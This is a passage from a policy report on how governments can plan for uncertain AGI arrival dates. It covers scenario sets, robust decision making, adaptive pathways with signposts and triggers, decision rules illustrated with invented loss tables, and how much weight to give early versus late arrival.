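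Writing a single story in such detail can be useful because the writers have to decide what would happen next at every step, which exposes gaps that a general description would hide. Readers can also compare the story with events. Kokotajlo wrote a similar story in 2021, which he and his co-authors say correctly anticipated the rise of chatbots, American limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

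One story still can't show how a plan would fare in other futures. The labour ministry could use *AI 2027* as source material for "Rapid replacement", but it would have to write the other three scenarios itself.

### How sets go wrong

Korinek called his middle scenario, AGI in about 20 years, the "baseline". An official could easily take that label as a reason to plan only for that scenario, and the set would then be no better than a single forecast. A set of four has no middle scenario, although officials may still adopt whichever one is closest to what they already expected.

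Wack thought every set of scenarios needed one without surprises, even though it rarely comes true, because managers who don't recognise their own view anywhere in a set will reject all of it. His team at Shell included one in which oil supply kept up with demand. For that to happen, companies had to find enormous new reserves in every region, producing countries had to sell more than was good for them, and supply had to continue without interruption. Shell's explorers gave the first condition a 30 percent chance in any one region. If there were only three regions and their chances were independent, the chance of success in all three would be under 3 percent.

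The ministry should examine its own comfortable business-as-usual scenario in the same way, but it may reach a different conclusion. Mass unemployment might not appear by 2035 if AI stops improving, employers are slow to adopt it, or new jobs replace the old ones. Any one of these might be enough, so the ministry's scenario is much more plausible than Shell's three miracles.

In some sets, AGI arrives in every scenario. RAND's eight scenarios all assume that it is developed. Sarma and colleagues say that a long stagnation in AI is plausible and would change the strategic picture, but they don't develop that scenario. Leaving out a future without AGI is defensible in a study of what AGI would do, but it is a serious fault in a set that a government uses to choose its spending, because every preparation for AGI will look useful if AGI always arrives. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report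 on an expert workshop, urges governments to prepare for the full range of AI futures, including AGI within five years. A full range should also include a future without AGI, which can still be eventful. In one version of the "Plateau" in CFG's set, AI progress slows but cyberattacks still cause chaos.

Planners can also confuse the date of AGI with the date of its effects. An official who reads "AGI in five years" may write down "mass unemployment in five years", forgetting that adoption takes time. The opposite mistake is to assume that little will happen until AGI arrives. In "Steady automation", a town loses a fifth of its jobs without AGI. Each scenario should therefore give separate dates for the technology, its adoption and its effects. Sarma and colleagues report that players' recommendations in RAND's games changed dramatically depending on how they defined AGI and how much time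 they thought they had.

A detailed story is easier to imagine than a vague one, and people often judge it more likely, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Each added detail actually makes a story less likely, since one more thing has to come true. Ten independent details that are each 90 percent likely have a 35 percent chance of all being right. If the ministry writes "Rapid replacement" as a gripping narrative and "Long lull" as a paragraph of statistics, its readers will probably overestimate the likelihood of the first. The ministry can reduce this effect by giving all four scenarios the same length and level of detail.

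### Which scenarios deserve a plan

A government can't prepare for every scenario its planners imagine. Sarma and colleagues suggest that it focus on scenarios that are plausible and consequential and that require preparation, especially those nobody has prepared for. They compare AGI to a crisis over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001, events a government needs a plan for even if it thinks they are unlikely.

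This test may favour alarming scenarios. Severe scenarios meet two of its three conditions more easily, and the third, plausibility, excludes very little because scenario planners call anything that could happen "plausible", even if it is unlikely. In the ministry's set, "Rapid replacement" easily passes, but "Long lull" might fail because a government already knows how to handle a recession. If officials then dropped it, they would lose the scenario that best shows the harm of training too few accountants.

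CFG made a choice of this kind openly. It thought powerful AI systems that anyone can download might spread without large-scale misuse. It left that combination out because misuse mattered more to policymakers and the set had to stay small, "not because it is unlikely". Someone who read only the finished scenarios could conclude that such systems always lead to disaster.

Sarma and colleagues reply to this worry that institutions tend to plan for futures that are comfortable and seem probable, so a push towards harder ones may only correct an existing bias. They add that plans for hard scenarios often turn out to be useful in easier ones. An emergency payment system, for example, would also help in an ordinary recession. But closing accountancy courses, which might save money in "Rapid replacement", would do harm in "Long lull".

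The ministry can avoid most of the difficulty by using the test only to decide which scenarios need a detailed response, then checking each response against all four to see whether it would do damage in the others. It could also interpret "demanding" more broadly. Abdelwahed and colleagues call a scenario challenging when it contradicts what the organisation expects. By that definition, "Rapid replacement" challenges a ministry that assumes AI will change little, and "Long lull" challenges an AI safety office whose staff all expect AGI by 2030.

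## How scenarios are turned into decisions

The labour ministry has its four scenarios, but it must now decide what to build immediately, what to put off and what to watch. Two methods let planners do this without agreeing on when AGI will arrive. In robust decision making, analysts test plans against many futures and fix the weaknesses they find. In adaptive pathways, planners write down in advance how they will change the plan as the future becomes clearer.

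### Robust decision making

Lempert and colleagues developed robust decision making at RAND. Analysts who use it work through four steps:

1. They list the plans open to the institution, including doing nothing.
2. They run each plan through a model, usually on a computer, in hundreds or thousands of futures that differ in the things nobody knows.
3. They look for the conditions in which each plan fails.
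4. They revise the plans to remove the worst failures, and test them again.

The ministry could start with two unknowns, the year AGI arrives and the number of years between its arrival and mass job losses. Combining every arrival year from 2027 to 2050 with every delay from one to ten years gives 240 futures. As before, a new benefit system takes five years to build, and a plan fails if the job losses begin before the system is ready.

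If the ministry starts building at the beginning of 2027, the system will be ready for 2032. This plan fails in only 10 of the 240 futures, those in which job losses begin before 2032. If the ministry waits for AGI before it starts building, it fails in 96 futures, all those in which job losses begin less than five years after AGI arrives. If employers adopt AGI quickly, waiting fails whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2050. Officials who favour waiting therefore need evidence that employers will take at least five years to adopt AGI, rather than a better forecast of when it will arrive.

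Starting at once has a different weakness, because in the 135 futures where job losses begin in 2043 or later, the system sits unused for more than ten years while its software ages. The ministry could instead prepare a flat payment to every adult, ready by the start of 2029, and build the full system only when AGI arrives. This plan fails in only one future, where AGI arrives in 2027 and job losses begin in 2028, and the full system never sits unused for more than five years. But the ministry would have to add the extra cost of up to four years of flat payments to the model and run it again.

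The share of futures in which the plan fails depends on the range of dates the ministry chose, so ten failures in 240 futures does not mean a 4 percent chance of failure. If the ministry had extended the arrival years to 2100, the same ten failures would be among 740 futures. The useful result is the description of the futures in which the plan fails, "job losses before 2032", but somebody still has to judge whether that is likely enough to worry about.

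An official can find a plan's failures by eye when there are two unknowns, but when there are twenty, analysts use software in a procedure called scenario discovery. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), a case study of using green space to reduce stress in Copenhagen, defines it as finding the combinations of inputs for which a proposed policy does worse than the alternatives. This reverses the order of work in a scenario workshop. The ministry's officials wrote four stories and then asked how their plans would fare in them, while an analyst using scenario discovery starts with the plan and then looks for the stories in which it would fail.

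*Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) compares this approach with others that energy analysts use. The main drawback is the work of exploring so many futures. The paper also rates a small set of written scenarios as only a minimal exploration of uncertainty, which seems too harsh for AGI. All 240 of the ministry's futures assume that AGI causes mass job losses within ten years of its arrival, so more runs of the model could not show that assumption to be wrong. Four stories by people who disagree about how AI affects jobs might differ from one another more than thousands of runs of one model do.

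### Adaptive pathways

The revised plan already leaves one decision for later, since the ministry builds the full system only when AGI arrives. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a method centred on such decisions. Planners form a strategic vision, commit to short-term actions, and set up a framework to guide later ones.

A pathway is one possible sequence of decisions. The ministry might begin by passing a law that permits emergency payments and linking tax and benefit records. If few jobs disappear, it stops there, but if many do, it introduces a flat payment and later a system that pays people according to their income. On another pathway, it begins by offering retraining places and introduces payments only if retrained people still can't find work.

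Planners compare several pathways because an early choice can rule out a later one. If the ministry begins with retraining but also signs a 15-year contract for software that can pay only people with an employment record, it will have to pay twice to switch to flat payments. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, think the method helps planners find such dependencies and also helps institutions paralysed by deep uncertainty. The second benefit is plausible, since an official who can't decide whether to build a large benefit system may still be able to decide on the law and the records.

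For each switch the ministry needs a signpost, such as the unemployment rate, and a trigger, the value at which it will change course. It can't set the trigger at the point where its present measures fail, because the next measure takes time to put in place. The trigger has to come earlier:

trigger = point of failure − (speed of change × lead time).

Suppose the existing benefit offices can cope until unemployment reaches 10 percent, and expanding them takes two years. If unemployment rises by half a point a year, as it might in "Steady automation", the ministry has to start expanding them when unemployment reaches 9 percent. In "Rapid replacement", unemployment rises from 5 to 18 percent in three years, or about 4.3 points a year. The expansion would then have to start at 1.3 percent, which is below the 5 percent where the rise begins, so the ministry would be too late if it waited for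 unemployment to rise.

The ministry can deal with this by shortening the lead time. If it could expand the offices in one year, the trigger would be 5.7 percent, but unemployment passes that level in any mild recession. It could also watch something that changes sooner, such as job advertisements for office staff or tests of what AI can do. Earlier signposts are less certain, so the ministry would have to accept more false alarms.

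### What different decision rules choose

Suppose the government has four options. It can wait, pay for standing capacity (permanent staff, testing ability, monitoring and contingency plans), run a crash programme that builds everything at full size now, or follow an adaptive plan, which keeps a modest capacity and scales it up when there are signs that AGI is close. The table gives the total loss in three scenarios, which is the cost of the plan plus the harm it fails to prevent. All the figures are invented, including the chances of 10, 30 and 60 percent.

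| Plan | AGI by 2029 (10%) | AGI in 2035 (30%) | No AGI before 2050 (60%) | Expected loss | Largest regret | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 40 | 0 | 22 | 60 | 100 |
| Standing capacity | 62 | 12 | 2 | 11.0 | 22 | 62 |
| Crash programme | 40 | 20 | 15 | 19 | 15 | 40 |
| Capacity scaled up on a signal | 50 | 12 | 3 | 10.4 | 10 | 50 |

The expected loss of standing capacity, for example, is 10 percent of 62 plus 30 percent of 12 plus 60 percent of 2, which is 11.0. A plan's regret is its loss minus the loss of the best plan for the same scenario. With AGI by 2029, the best plan is the crash programme, which loses 40, so the regret of standing capacity is 62 minus 40, or 22. Its regret is zero in the 2035 scenario and 2 if AGI does not come, so its largest regret is 22.

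Waiting has the highest expected loss of the four options because the loss is so large if AGI arrives before 2050. A minister who plans only for the most likely future will still choose to wait, because there is a 60 percent chance that AGI does not arrive before 2050, and in that case waiting causes no loss.

A minister who follows Gardiner's maximin rule will choose the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. That plan is the crash programme, with a worst loss of 40, compared with 50 or more for the others. But this minister looks only at the 2029 column and would choose the same plan even if the chance of AGI by then were one in a million.

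A minister who minimises expected loss and one who minimises the largest regret both choose to scale up on a signal. The expected loss of this plan is only slightly lower than that of standing capacity (10.4 against 11.0), and that ranking depends on the probabilities assigned to the scenarios. The plan also has the smallest maximum regret, because it never does much worse than the best plan for any scenario. This second result doesn't depend on the probabilities.

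Robust decision making usually applies a looser test, which a plan passes if it does acceptably well across the futures. If the government will accept a regret of up to 15, the crash programme and the scaled-up capacity both pass, and at 25 standing capacity passes too. Setting that limit is a political choice about how much failure the public should bear, and analysts can't make it for the government.

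The best option stays the same across a wide range of probabilities. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2029 varies, while the 2035 scenario stays half as likely as no AGI before 2050. Scaling up on a signal then has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of AGI by 2029 is between about 5 and 52 percent. Standing capacity is slightly better below that range, and the crash programme is better above it. So if one adviser puts the chance at 10 percent and another at 40 percent, the government can choose to scale up on a signal without settling which of them is right.

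The signal matters much more. If it fails to appear before AGI arrives in 2029, the adaptive plan loses 62 in that scenario, as standing capacity does. Its expected loss rises to 11.6 and its largest regret to 22. Standing capacity is then at least as good in every scenario and slightly cheaper, because the government no longer pays for a signal that doesn't work. The rules now disagree:

| Aim | Choice if the signal works | Choice if the signal fails |
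|---|---|---|
| Do best in the most likely future | Wait | Wait |
| Lowest expected loss | Capacity scaled up on a signal | Standing capacity |
| Smallest largest regret | Capacity scaled up on a signal | Crash programme |
| Least bad worst loss | Crash programme | Crash programme |

In practice the government won't know whether the signal will work. The adaptive plan has a lower expected loss than standing capacity only if the signal is more likely than not to appear in time. The signal could also be a false alarm, leading the government to expand its capacity unnecessarily. If that would raise the loss in the scenario without AGI from 3 to 10, a one-in-seven chance of a false alarm is enough to cancel the plan's advantage.

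A government that minimises its largest regret has to choose the crash programme once it lists "AGI by 2029 with no warning" as a possible scenario, because the adaptive plan has a regret of 22 in that scenario. This holds even if the government thinks the signal is almost certain to work. Regret also depends on which plans are on the list. If officials remove the crash programme from the original table, the largest regret of standing capacity falls from 22 to 12, although the plan itself has not changed. A minister could therefore make a preferred plan look better by leaving other plans off the list.

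All these calculations assume that the government's choice does not affect when AGI arrives. This is reasonable for a benefit system, but not for research subsidies or a treaty. Sarma and colleagues suggest asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how the likely dates would change under a different investment policy or a diplomatic agreement. A government choosing among such policies would need a separate set of probabilities for each row.

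### Ord's objection to minimising regret

*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview, lists 14 mistakes that Ord thinks people make about AGI timelines. One is choosing the plan that minimises regret instead of the one that does the most good.

Ord again uses the example of the five-year book. If transformative AI arrived while the publisher was typesetting the finished manuscript, he would feel terrible about the wasted years. People who imagine that feeling tend to avoid long projects. Ord says no textbook on rationality tells people to decide by whether they might end up feeling like "a chump", and he thinks they should compare expected values instead.

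Some textbooks teach a rule of minimising the largest possible regret, where regret means the value lost by not making the best choice, rather than the feeling Ord describes. Suppose the book is worth 10 if AI arrives late and nothing if AI comes first, while a few articles are worth 2 either way. Writing the book leads to a regret of 2 if AI comes first, and writing the articles leads to a regret of 8 if AI comes late. Someone following the rule will therefore write the book, as Ord would. Someone who avoids the book only for fear of wasted work overlooks the regret of a missed opportunity.

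The formal rule and expected value can still lead to different choices. If the book is worth only 3, the largest regret is 2 for the book and 1 for the articles, so the rule selects the articles. With a 20 percent chance that AI comes first, the book's expected value is 2.4, more than the articles' 2. By Ord's standard the rule gives the wrong answer, because it gives a future with a 20 percent chance as much weight as one with an 80 percent chance.

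That is a good reason not to use the regret rule when people have odds they trust, but a government planning for AGI often has no such odds. The ministry could apply both rules and examine the plan more closely when the results differ. Fear of looking foolish is a problem under either rule. Everyone can see an expensive payment system that nobody needed, so a minister may fear blame for it more than the much larger loss from having no system when it is needed.

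### Which policies depend on the date

Sarma and colleagues separate policies that are useful at any arrival date from those that make sense only for some dates. They also ask what kind of evidence should set the timing of each policy.

| Policy | What should set its timing | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | Capabilities that a model has demonstrated | Access to unreleased models, and people able to test them |
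| Research, computing centres and training of specialists | Nothing, since support should be continuous | Steady funding |
| Jobs, benefits and retraining | Measured effects on employment, wages and productivity | Room in the budget, laws, and systems that can expand |

Sarma and colleagues advise security agencies to assume the earlier of the plausible dates, because a dangerous capability is a threat before anyone sells it. They also say that a test result alone isn't enough to judge the threat. A model that finds flaws in software may help defenders as much as attackers, and someone with a recipe for a pathogen may still be unable to make it.

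The argument for continuous research support is that laboratories, skilled people and computing centres take years to develop, so stopping and starting with each new forecast wastes money. But the value of research depends on when AGI arrives. A ten-year programme loses much of its value if AGI arrives in five years and does the same work in months. Public money for more capable AI may also bring AGI closer, so it is not only preparation. The argument is stronger for research on testing and safety, which is useful whenever AGI arrives and much less likely to hasten it.

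Sarma and colleagues concede that waiting for measured effects before helping workers assumes disruption will take years. If AI automated a wide range of office work at once, the help would come too late, as it does with the unemployment trigger in "Rapid replacement". Sarma and colleagues also argue for building the means of helping early because voters may stop supporting AI research if the government neglects people who lose their jobs to it.

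The three kinds of policy overlap. If a company shows that its AI can find and fix software flaws without help, a security agency has to respond at once. The same result also gives a labour ministry early evidence that some programmers' jobs are at risk, before any losses appear in the unemployment figures.

### Testing triggers against the events of 2026

Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues proposed that planners revise the assumptions behind later arrival dates if AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. By October, there was evidence on how well each trigger would work.

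In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) said that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. That is about half of the trigger value, but it covers only one company. People still supervise the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

Whether the trigger has been reached depends on what counts as "substantially automated". Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. An official who counted lines of code would have called a review by the summer, while one who counted projects led by AI would still be waiting. A ministry that adopts this trigger should therefore name the measure, the companies it covers and the person who checks the figures. Sarma and colleagues expect companies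 to hesitate to publish such figures, since each may fear helping its competitors or inviting regulation, and they suggest an agreement under which all the companies report in the same way.

Claude's share rose by about 25 points in six months. At that rate, it would pass 50 percent around February 2027. To finish revising its plans before then, a government that needed six months of lead time should have started in about August, when the share reached 25 percent. Two readings are weak evidence of a trend, and the growth could easily slow. But a six-month review would be a small burden compared with finding out too late that the growth had continued.

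The test for long software projects failed in another way. METR measures the length of tasks that an AI completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need to do them. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. Planners are supposed to reconsider at two weeks of full-time work, or about 80 hours, but the measure becomes unreliable above a fifth of that length.

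Anthropic wrote in June that the length of task AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, AI would go from 16-hour tasks to 80-hour tasks in a little over nine months. Counting from March, when METR tested the Mythos model, AI would reach 80 hours around the end of 2026. It could happen earlier, because 16 hours was a minimum, or much later, if Naam is right that AI manages far shorter tasks in real work than in tests. METR's current measure can't show which.

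When AI outgrows a test used as a signpost, the test stops giving new readings, and a minister could conclude that nothing has happened. The plan should therefore say what officials will do when a signpost stops working. The simplest rule is to hold a review, since an AI that has outgrown a test can do even its hardest tasks.

Other signposts have stopped being useful just as quickly. Sarma and colleagues listed FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, among the tests on which leading models were still well below experts. QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath's hardest level, and that Epoch AI, which runs the test, considered it saturated. On an older exam covering 57 subjects, models' scores rose from 43 percent in 2020 to 86 percent in 2023, close to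 the level of human experts, and then became too similar to tell the models apart.

High scores can also cause false alarms. On that exam, GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option 57 percent of the time, which suggests it may have seen some of the questions in training. Sarma and colleagues recommend using secret test questions, changing the tests every month, and reading several indicators together. They think yearly reviews would be too slow if AGI arrived in the late 2020s.

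OpenAI acted on a threshold it had set in advance for dangerous cyber capability. Its safety framework has a level called "Critical", which no model had reached before 2026. *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, August 2026) reported that the company said it could not rule out that Astra would reach this level, and that it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) then confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, September 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

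OpenAI introduced the first controls when it thought a model might reach the Critical threshold, and it added restrictions when it confirmed the result. The change was also quick. OpenAI had first treated a new model as "High", the level below Critical, in February, so a government that reviewed its cyber policy once a year could have missed the interval between the two levels.

This is only one success, in favourable conditions. A single company set the threshold, ran the tests and controlled the product, and it could restrict some functions while selling the rest. A government would have to get test results from a company that may not want to share them, and then persuade or compel that company to act.

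### Whether triggers should be automatic

Sarma and colleagues warn against using indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people disagree about what crossing them means, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. AI systems have passed professional exams and exhausted tests meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues would instead use indicators to organise a continuing assessment, without committing anyone to a particular response.

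The 2026 evidence supports part of this warning. If a law had imposed limits on AI companies once AI did half of AI research, lawyers could now be arguing about whether to measure that half by code or by projects. If the law had instead set a threshold of 80 hours on METR's measure, nobody could have shown that a model had met it.

But the limited effect of earlier milestones can also be an argument for automatic triggers. No government had promised to act when AI passed a professional exam, so it is not surprising that none did. Officials who are free to decide each time can always find a reason to wait for one more result. OpenAI, by contrast, committed itself before it knew which model would reach the threshold, and when one did, it restricted a product it could have sold.

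The warning is much stronger against automatic responses than against automatic reviews, which Sarma and colleagues themselves seem to want when they call for explicit triggers for reassessment. A false alarm that leads to a review costs some weeks of staff time. A false alarm that leads to a ban could close companies that never reopen. The government can therefore let the cost of a mistake decide how automatic each step should be:

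- A review could start automatically, with a date by which the minister has to publish the result.
- Cheap steps that officials can easily reverse, such as moving staff to testing, could also be automatic.
- Emergency payments could begin by default when unemployment in office jobs passes a set level, unless the minister publishes a reason to stop them.
- New limits on AI or taxes on automation should need a vote at the time, when legislators know what the AI can do and who would pay.

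A commitment is also worth little if those who made it can withdraw it when it becomes inconvenient. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company may have been right that pausing while others continued would achieve little, but anyone whose plans relied on the pledge had to revise them. Parliament could make a government's triggers harder to withdraw by putting the review and its deadline into law. A later minister could still reject the review's findings, but would have to do so publicly.

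## Which arrival dates to give most weight

An adaptive plan still needs a budget, and money a government spends preparing for AGI by 2030 can't also pay for a training programme that matters only after 2035. Some planners would give the most weight to early arrival even if they think it unlikely. Others reply that AGI will probably come later, when slow preparations have had time to work.

### Probability multiplied by leverage

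Both sides agree that the weight of an arrival date should be its probability multiplied by the difference that planning for it can make. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor call the second factor "leverage" in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026).

Suppose a government estimates a 20 percent chance that AGI arrives by 2030 (early) and a 40 percent chance that it arrives between 2031 and 2040 (middle). The early date is half as likely, so a month of an official's work preparing for it is worth as much as a month on the middle date only if it would prevent twice as much harm. If a month spent on the middle date would prevent 4 units of harm should AGI arrive then, its expected benefit is 40 percent of 4, or 1.6. A month spent on the early date would have to prevent 8 units to match that. If it would prevent only 6, the official should work on the middle date.

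The rule applies to the next month of work, and each extra month usually achieves less than the one before. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the value of a little extra work on it is proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is the total work it will receive. On that assumption, a government with 30 officials should assign 10 to the early date and 20 to the middle one if their work is equally effective at both. If their work is twice as effective at the early date, it should assign 15 to each, and if three times as effective, 18 to the early date and 12 to the middle one.

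A government *hedges* towards early arrival when it assigns more staff to prepare for it than its probability alone would warrant. For example, if late arrival is twice as likely as early arrival, a government with 30 officials might assign 15 to early arrival instead of 10. Assigning all 30 would be a bet, because nobody would be preparing for the more likely date.

### The case for early dates

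If AGI arrives in 2028, few institutions will have a plan, so a first plan could make a large difference. One more official working on the problem in 2026 will matter less if AGI arrives in 2040, because many more people will have had time to work on it by then.

Cotton-Barratt tried to measure this using estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He compared AI of roughly human level arriving within 20 years with its arrival in the 50 years after that. By their median estimates, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely, present work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and the later problem would eventually receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these ratios gives 3.3, so extra work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as extra work on later arrival.

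The result depends heavily on the third number, which only five people estimated. Their answers ran from 1.4 to 30, which gives a final figure between about 0.5 and 10 if the other medians are unchanged. Cotton-Barratt also built a second model, in which work done today attracts more work later. In that model, the later date was about 1.5 times as valuable. He concluded that neither date was better by orders of magnitude, and leaned weakly towards more work on early arrival.

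Planners also know more about an early arrival, since they can probably name the companies, governments and general method involved. Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that it is easier to switch from early plans to later ones than the other way round. If 2030 passes without AGI, officials can write a new plan, but a government that had planned only for 2040 could not recover the lost years if AGI arrived sooner. Delaney makes an exception for work that needs many consecutive years, such as building up a profession.

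In *Timelines to what?*, Trevor Levin (2026) shows how far leverage can change the weights. He starts with AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough view of when people will make the most important decisions about AI, which may be before or after AGI arrives. Levin then triples the weight of the years before 2029 and cuts that of the years after 2036 to a third.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Multiplier | Final weight |
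|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Levin applies these weights to someone considering a two-year master's degree that would make them 40 percent more effective in policy work. The degree would be worth taking without the multipliers, but they reverse that result because the student would be away during the years that count most.

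He took the multipliers from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and says they may be totally wrong. The ranking of the periods depends on these multipliers, which nobody has measured. If the early multiplier were 1.5 and the late one two-thirds, the period before 2029 would get 24 percent and the period after 2036 would get 28 percent.

### MacAskill and Taylor's comparison of 2027, 2035 and 2045

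MacAskill and Taylor think the usual case for early dates overlooks that preventing a disaster is worth more if the world does well afterward, and that how well it does may depend on when AI arrives. They compare three dates for the full automation of AI research, a narrower threshold than AGI.

| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who probably leads | A present American front-runner | An American developer, perhaps a new one, with a substantial chance of China | The United States or China, about equally likely |
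| State of the world | Little AI use outside software, and no binding international agreement on transformative AI | A decade of experience with AI at today's level or better | AI deeply integrated into the economy |
| Value of the future without an AI takeover (Taylor) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| The same (MacAskill) | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Each of them calculated the values by multiplying four probabilities: that no tiny group seizes power, that no other catastrophe happens, that enough people with good values have influence, and that those people avoid serious mistakes in working out and pursuing what they value. The 2027 future loses value mainly because a few people might seize power while AI is improving very quickly, and the 2045 future mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, would have more influence.

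On these figures, the future is worth more if AGI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027, by 29 percent on Taylor's estimate and 54 percent on MacAskill's. Cutting the risk of an AI takeover by 1 percentage point if AGI arrives in 2035 would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points if it arrives in 2027. This assumes the two dates are equally likely. If 2027 were half as likely as 2035, the 2027 reduction would have to be about 2.6 to 3.1 points.

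MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers could meet the first test, since they can start at once on a neglected problem. Donors probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well by the end of 2027, so they should concentrate on dates nearer 2035. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, 2045 looks best. Their work matters only if humanity has avoided an AI takeover, which seems more likely with more time to prepare.

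MacAskill and Taylor call the work a rough note and say that on another day they might have ranked 2027 first. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 also multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, although this doesn't change the ranking.

A labour minister does not need to estimate the value of the long-term future, but the same reasoning applies to her. An emergency payment system does more good if the banks and the tax office are still working. If she expects an early AGI to bring cyberattacks that disable both, her system will do less good at the early date than she might think, unless another agency protects them.

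### Slow investments and the shortest dates

If AGI arrives in 2035, governments, companies and technology will be different from today's. Ord points out in the Forethought essay that large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote it. By 2035, American limits on chip exports may have pushed China into building its own strong chip industry, and a war over Taiwan may have cut off the West's largest source of chips. He therefore advises people who take later dates seriously to rely less on the details of today's world. A government could follow this advice by writing a law that covers any developer of a sufficiently capable model, instead of relying on agreements with the two or three companies that lead now.

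If AGI arrives later, projects that take years also have time to succeed. Ord recalls that ten years ago the researcher Allan Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance", a term Ord did not understand at the time. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want to hire them. Anyone who had been sure in 2016 that AGI would arrive by 2020 would not have tried to start it. Ord's example is a success, though, and many new fields never grow.

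Suppose the government in the earlier example needs people who can test AI systems. A six-month course for existing staff would avoid 3 units of harm whether AGI came early or in the middle period. A four-year degree programme starting in 2027 would produce no graduates in time if AGI came early, but would avoid 6 units of harm if it came in the middle period.

| Option | Early 20%, middle 40% | Early 40%, middle 20% |
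|---|---|---|
| Six-month course | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Four-year degree | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The degree is the better choice if the middle date is twice as likely as the early one, even though it would be useless if AGI arrived early. The course is worth the same at either date, so a government that can't agree on the odds may prefer it.

Sarma and colleagues accept that many preparations would come too late if AGI arrives on the earliest dates. They write that most of their proposals for research on better forecasting "will not matter" in that case, because AI would overtake them. They still recommend all of the proposals, because nobody knows which dates are right and doing unnecessary forecasting research would be a far smaller mistake than neglecting it.

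Early dates offer high leverage only for some measures. If AGI arrives in 2028, a draft emergency law may have very high leverage, while a new university department would have almost none. A planner who favours early dates therefore has to name measures that would be ready in time. Once those are funded, the remaining money should go to preparing for later dates.

### Different advice for governments and specialists

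Ord strongly recommends that governments, civil society and academics hedge more against early arrival. He gives nearly the opposite advice to people already working to make the arrival of AI go well. He thinks they already hedge strongly, may even be betting on early dates, and probably undervalue work that takes five years or more.

The two pieces of advice are consistent, because extra work is worth less where others have done a lot. Suppose again that the early date is half as likely as the middle one and that work is equally effective at both. If a ministry has one official working on early arrival and ten on the middle period, adding an official to early arrival is worth five times as much as adding one to the middle period. If the specialists have 40 people on early arrival and 20 on the middle period, their next person is worth four times as much on the middle period. The specialists'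 work can't replace the ministry's, because research on controlling AI doesn't provide unemployment benefits.

Ord admits that he doesn't know how specialists divide their time. In the discussion of the Forethought essay, one reader disputed his claim, saying that researchers working on problems other than controlling AI almost never consider how anyone would solve them if AI came soon. If so, specialists may give early dates too much weight in work on controlling AI and too little in work on other problems. Levin isn't sure that the present division is far wrong.

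Donors disagree widely about how much to give away before 2030. According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill suggested in a draft that a large donor might give away 5 percent of its present budget by then and invest the rest. Manifund suggests 30 to 50 percent, because it expects charitable funding to grow faster than investments in AI, which would make money given later less valuable.

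Delaney would have people specialise in different arrival dates, even if they agree about the odds. Staff at leading AI companies and in key government posts would concentrate on very early dates, and people still at school on later ones. As a rough overall guide, he suggests planning around the date by which one thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AGI will have arrived. On Ord's figures for transformative AI, that date is about 2033, five years before Ord's median.

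A government's cybersecurity agency could give most weight to the next three or four years, when it may be the only body able to respond. An education ministry could give most weight to the late 2030s, because a child starting school now will still be a pupil then. The labour ministry has to cover both periods, with a quick emergency payment for an early arrival and slower reforms for a later one. Someone in central government should also check the departments' plans together, because sensible individual choices could still leave a decade that nobody is preparing for.

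### When a named year passes without AGI

Planning for an early date can also damage later plans. If the chance of AGI by 2030 is 20 to 50 percent, a minister who wins money by announcing that it will arrive by then has at least an even chance of being wrong in public. Her successor may then struggle to get money to prepare for 2035, when AGI might come. Cotton-Barratt warned in 2015 that work on early arrival could "look silly" if it grew large and seemed too confident.

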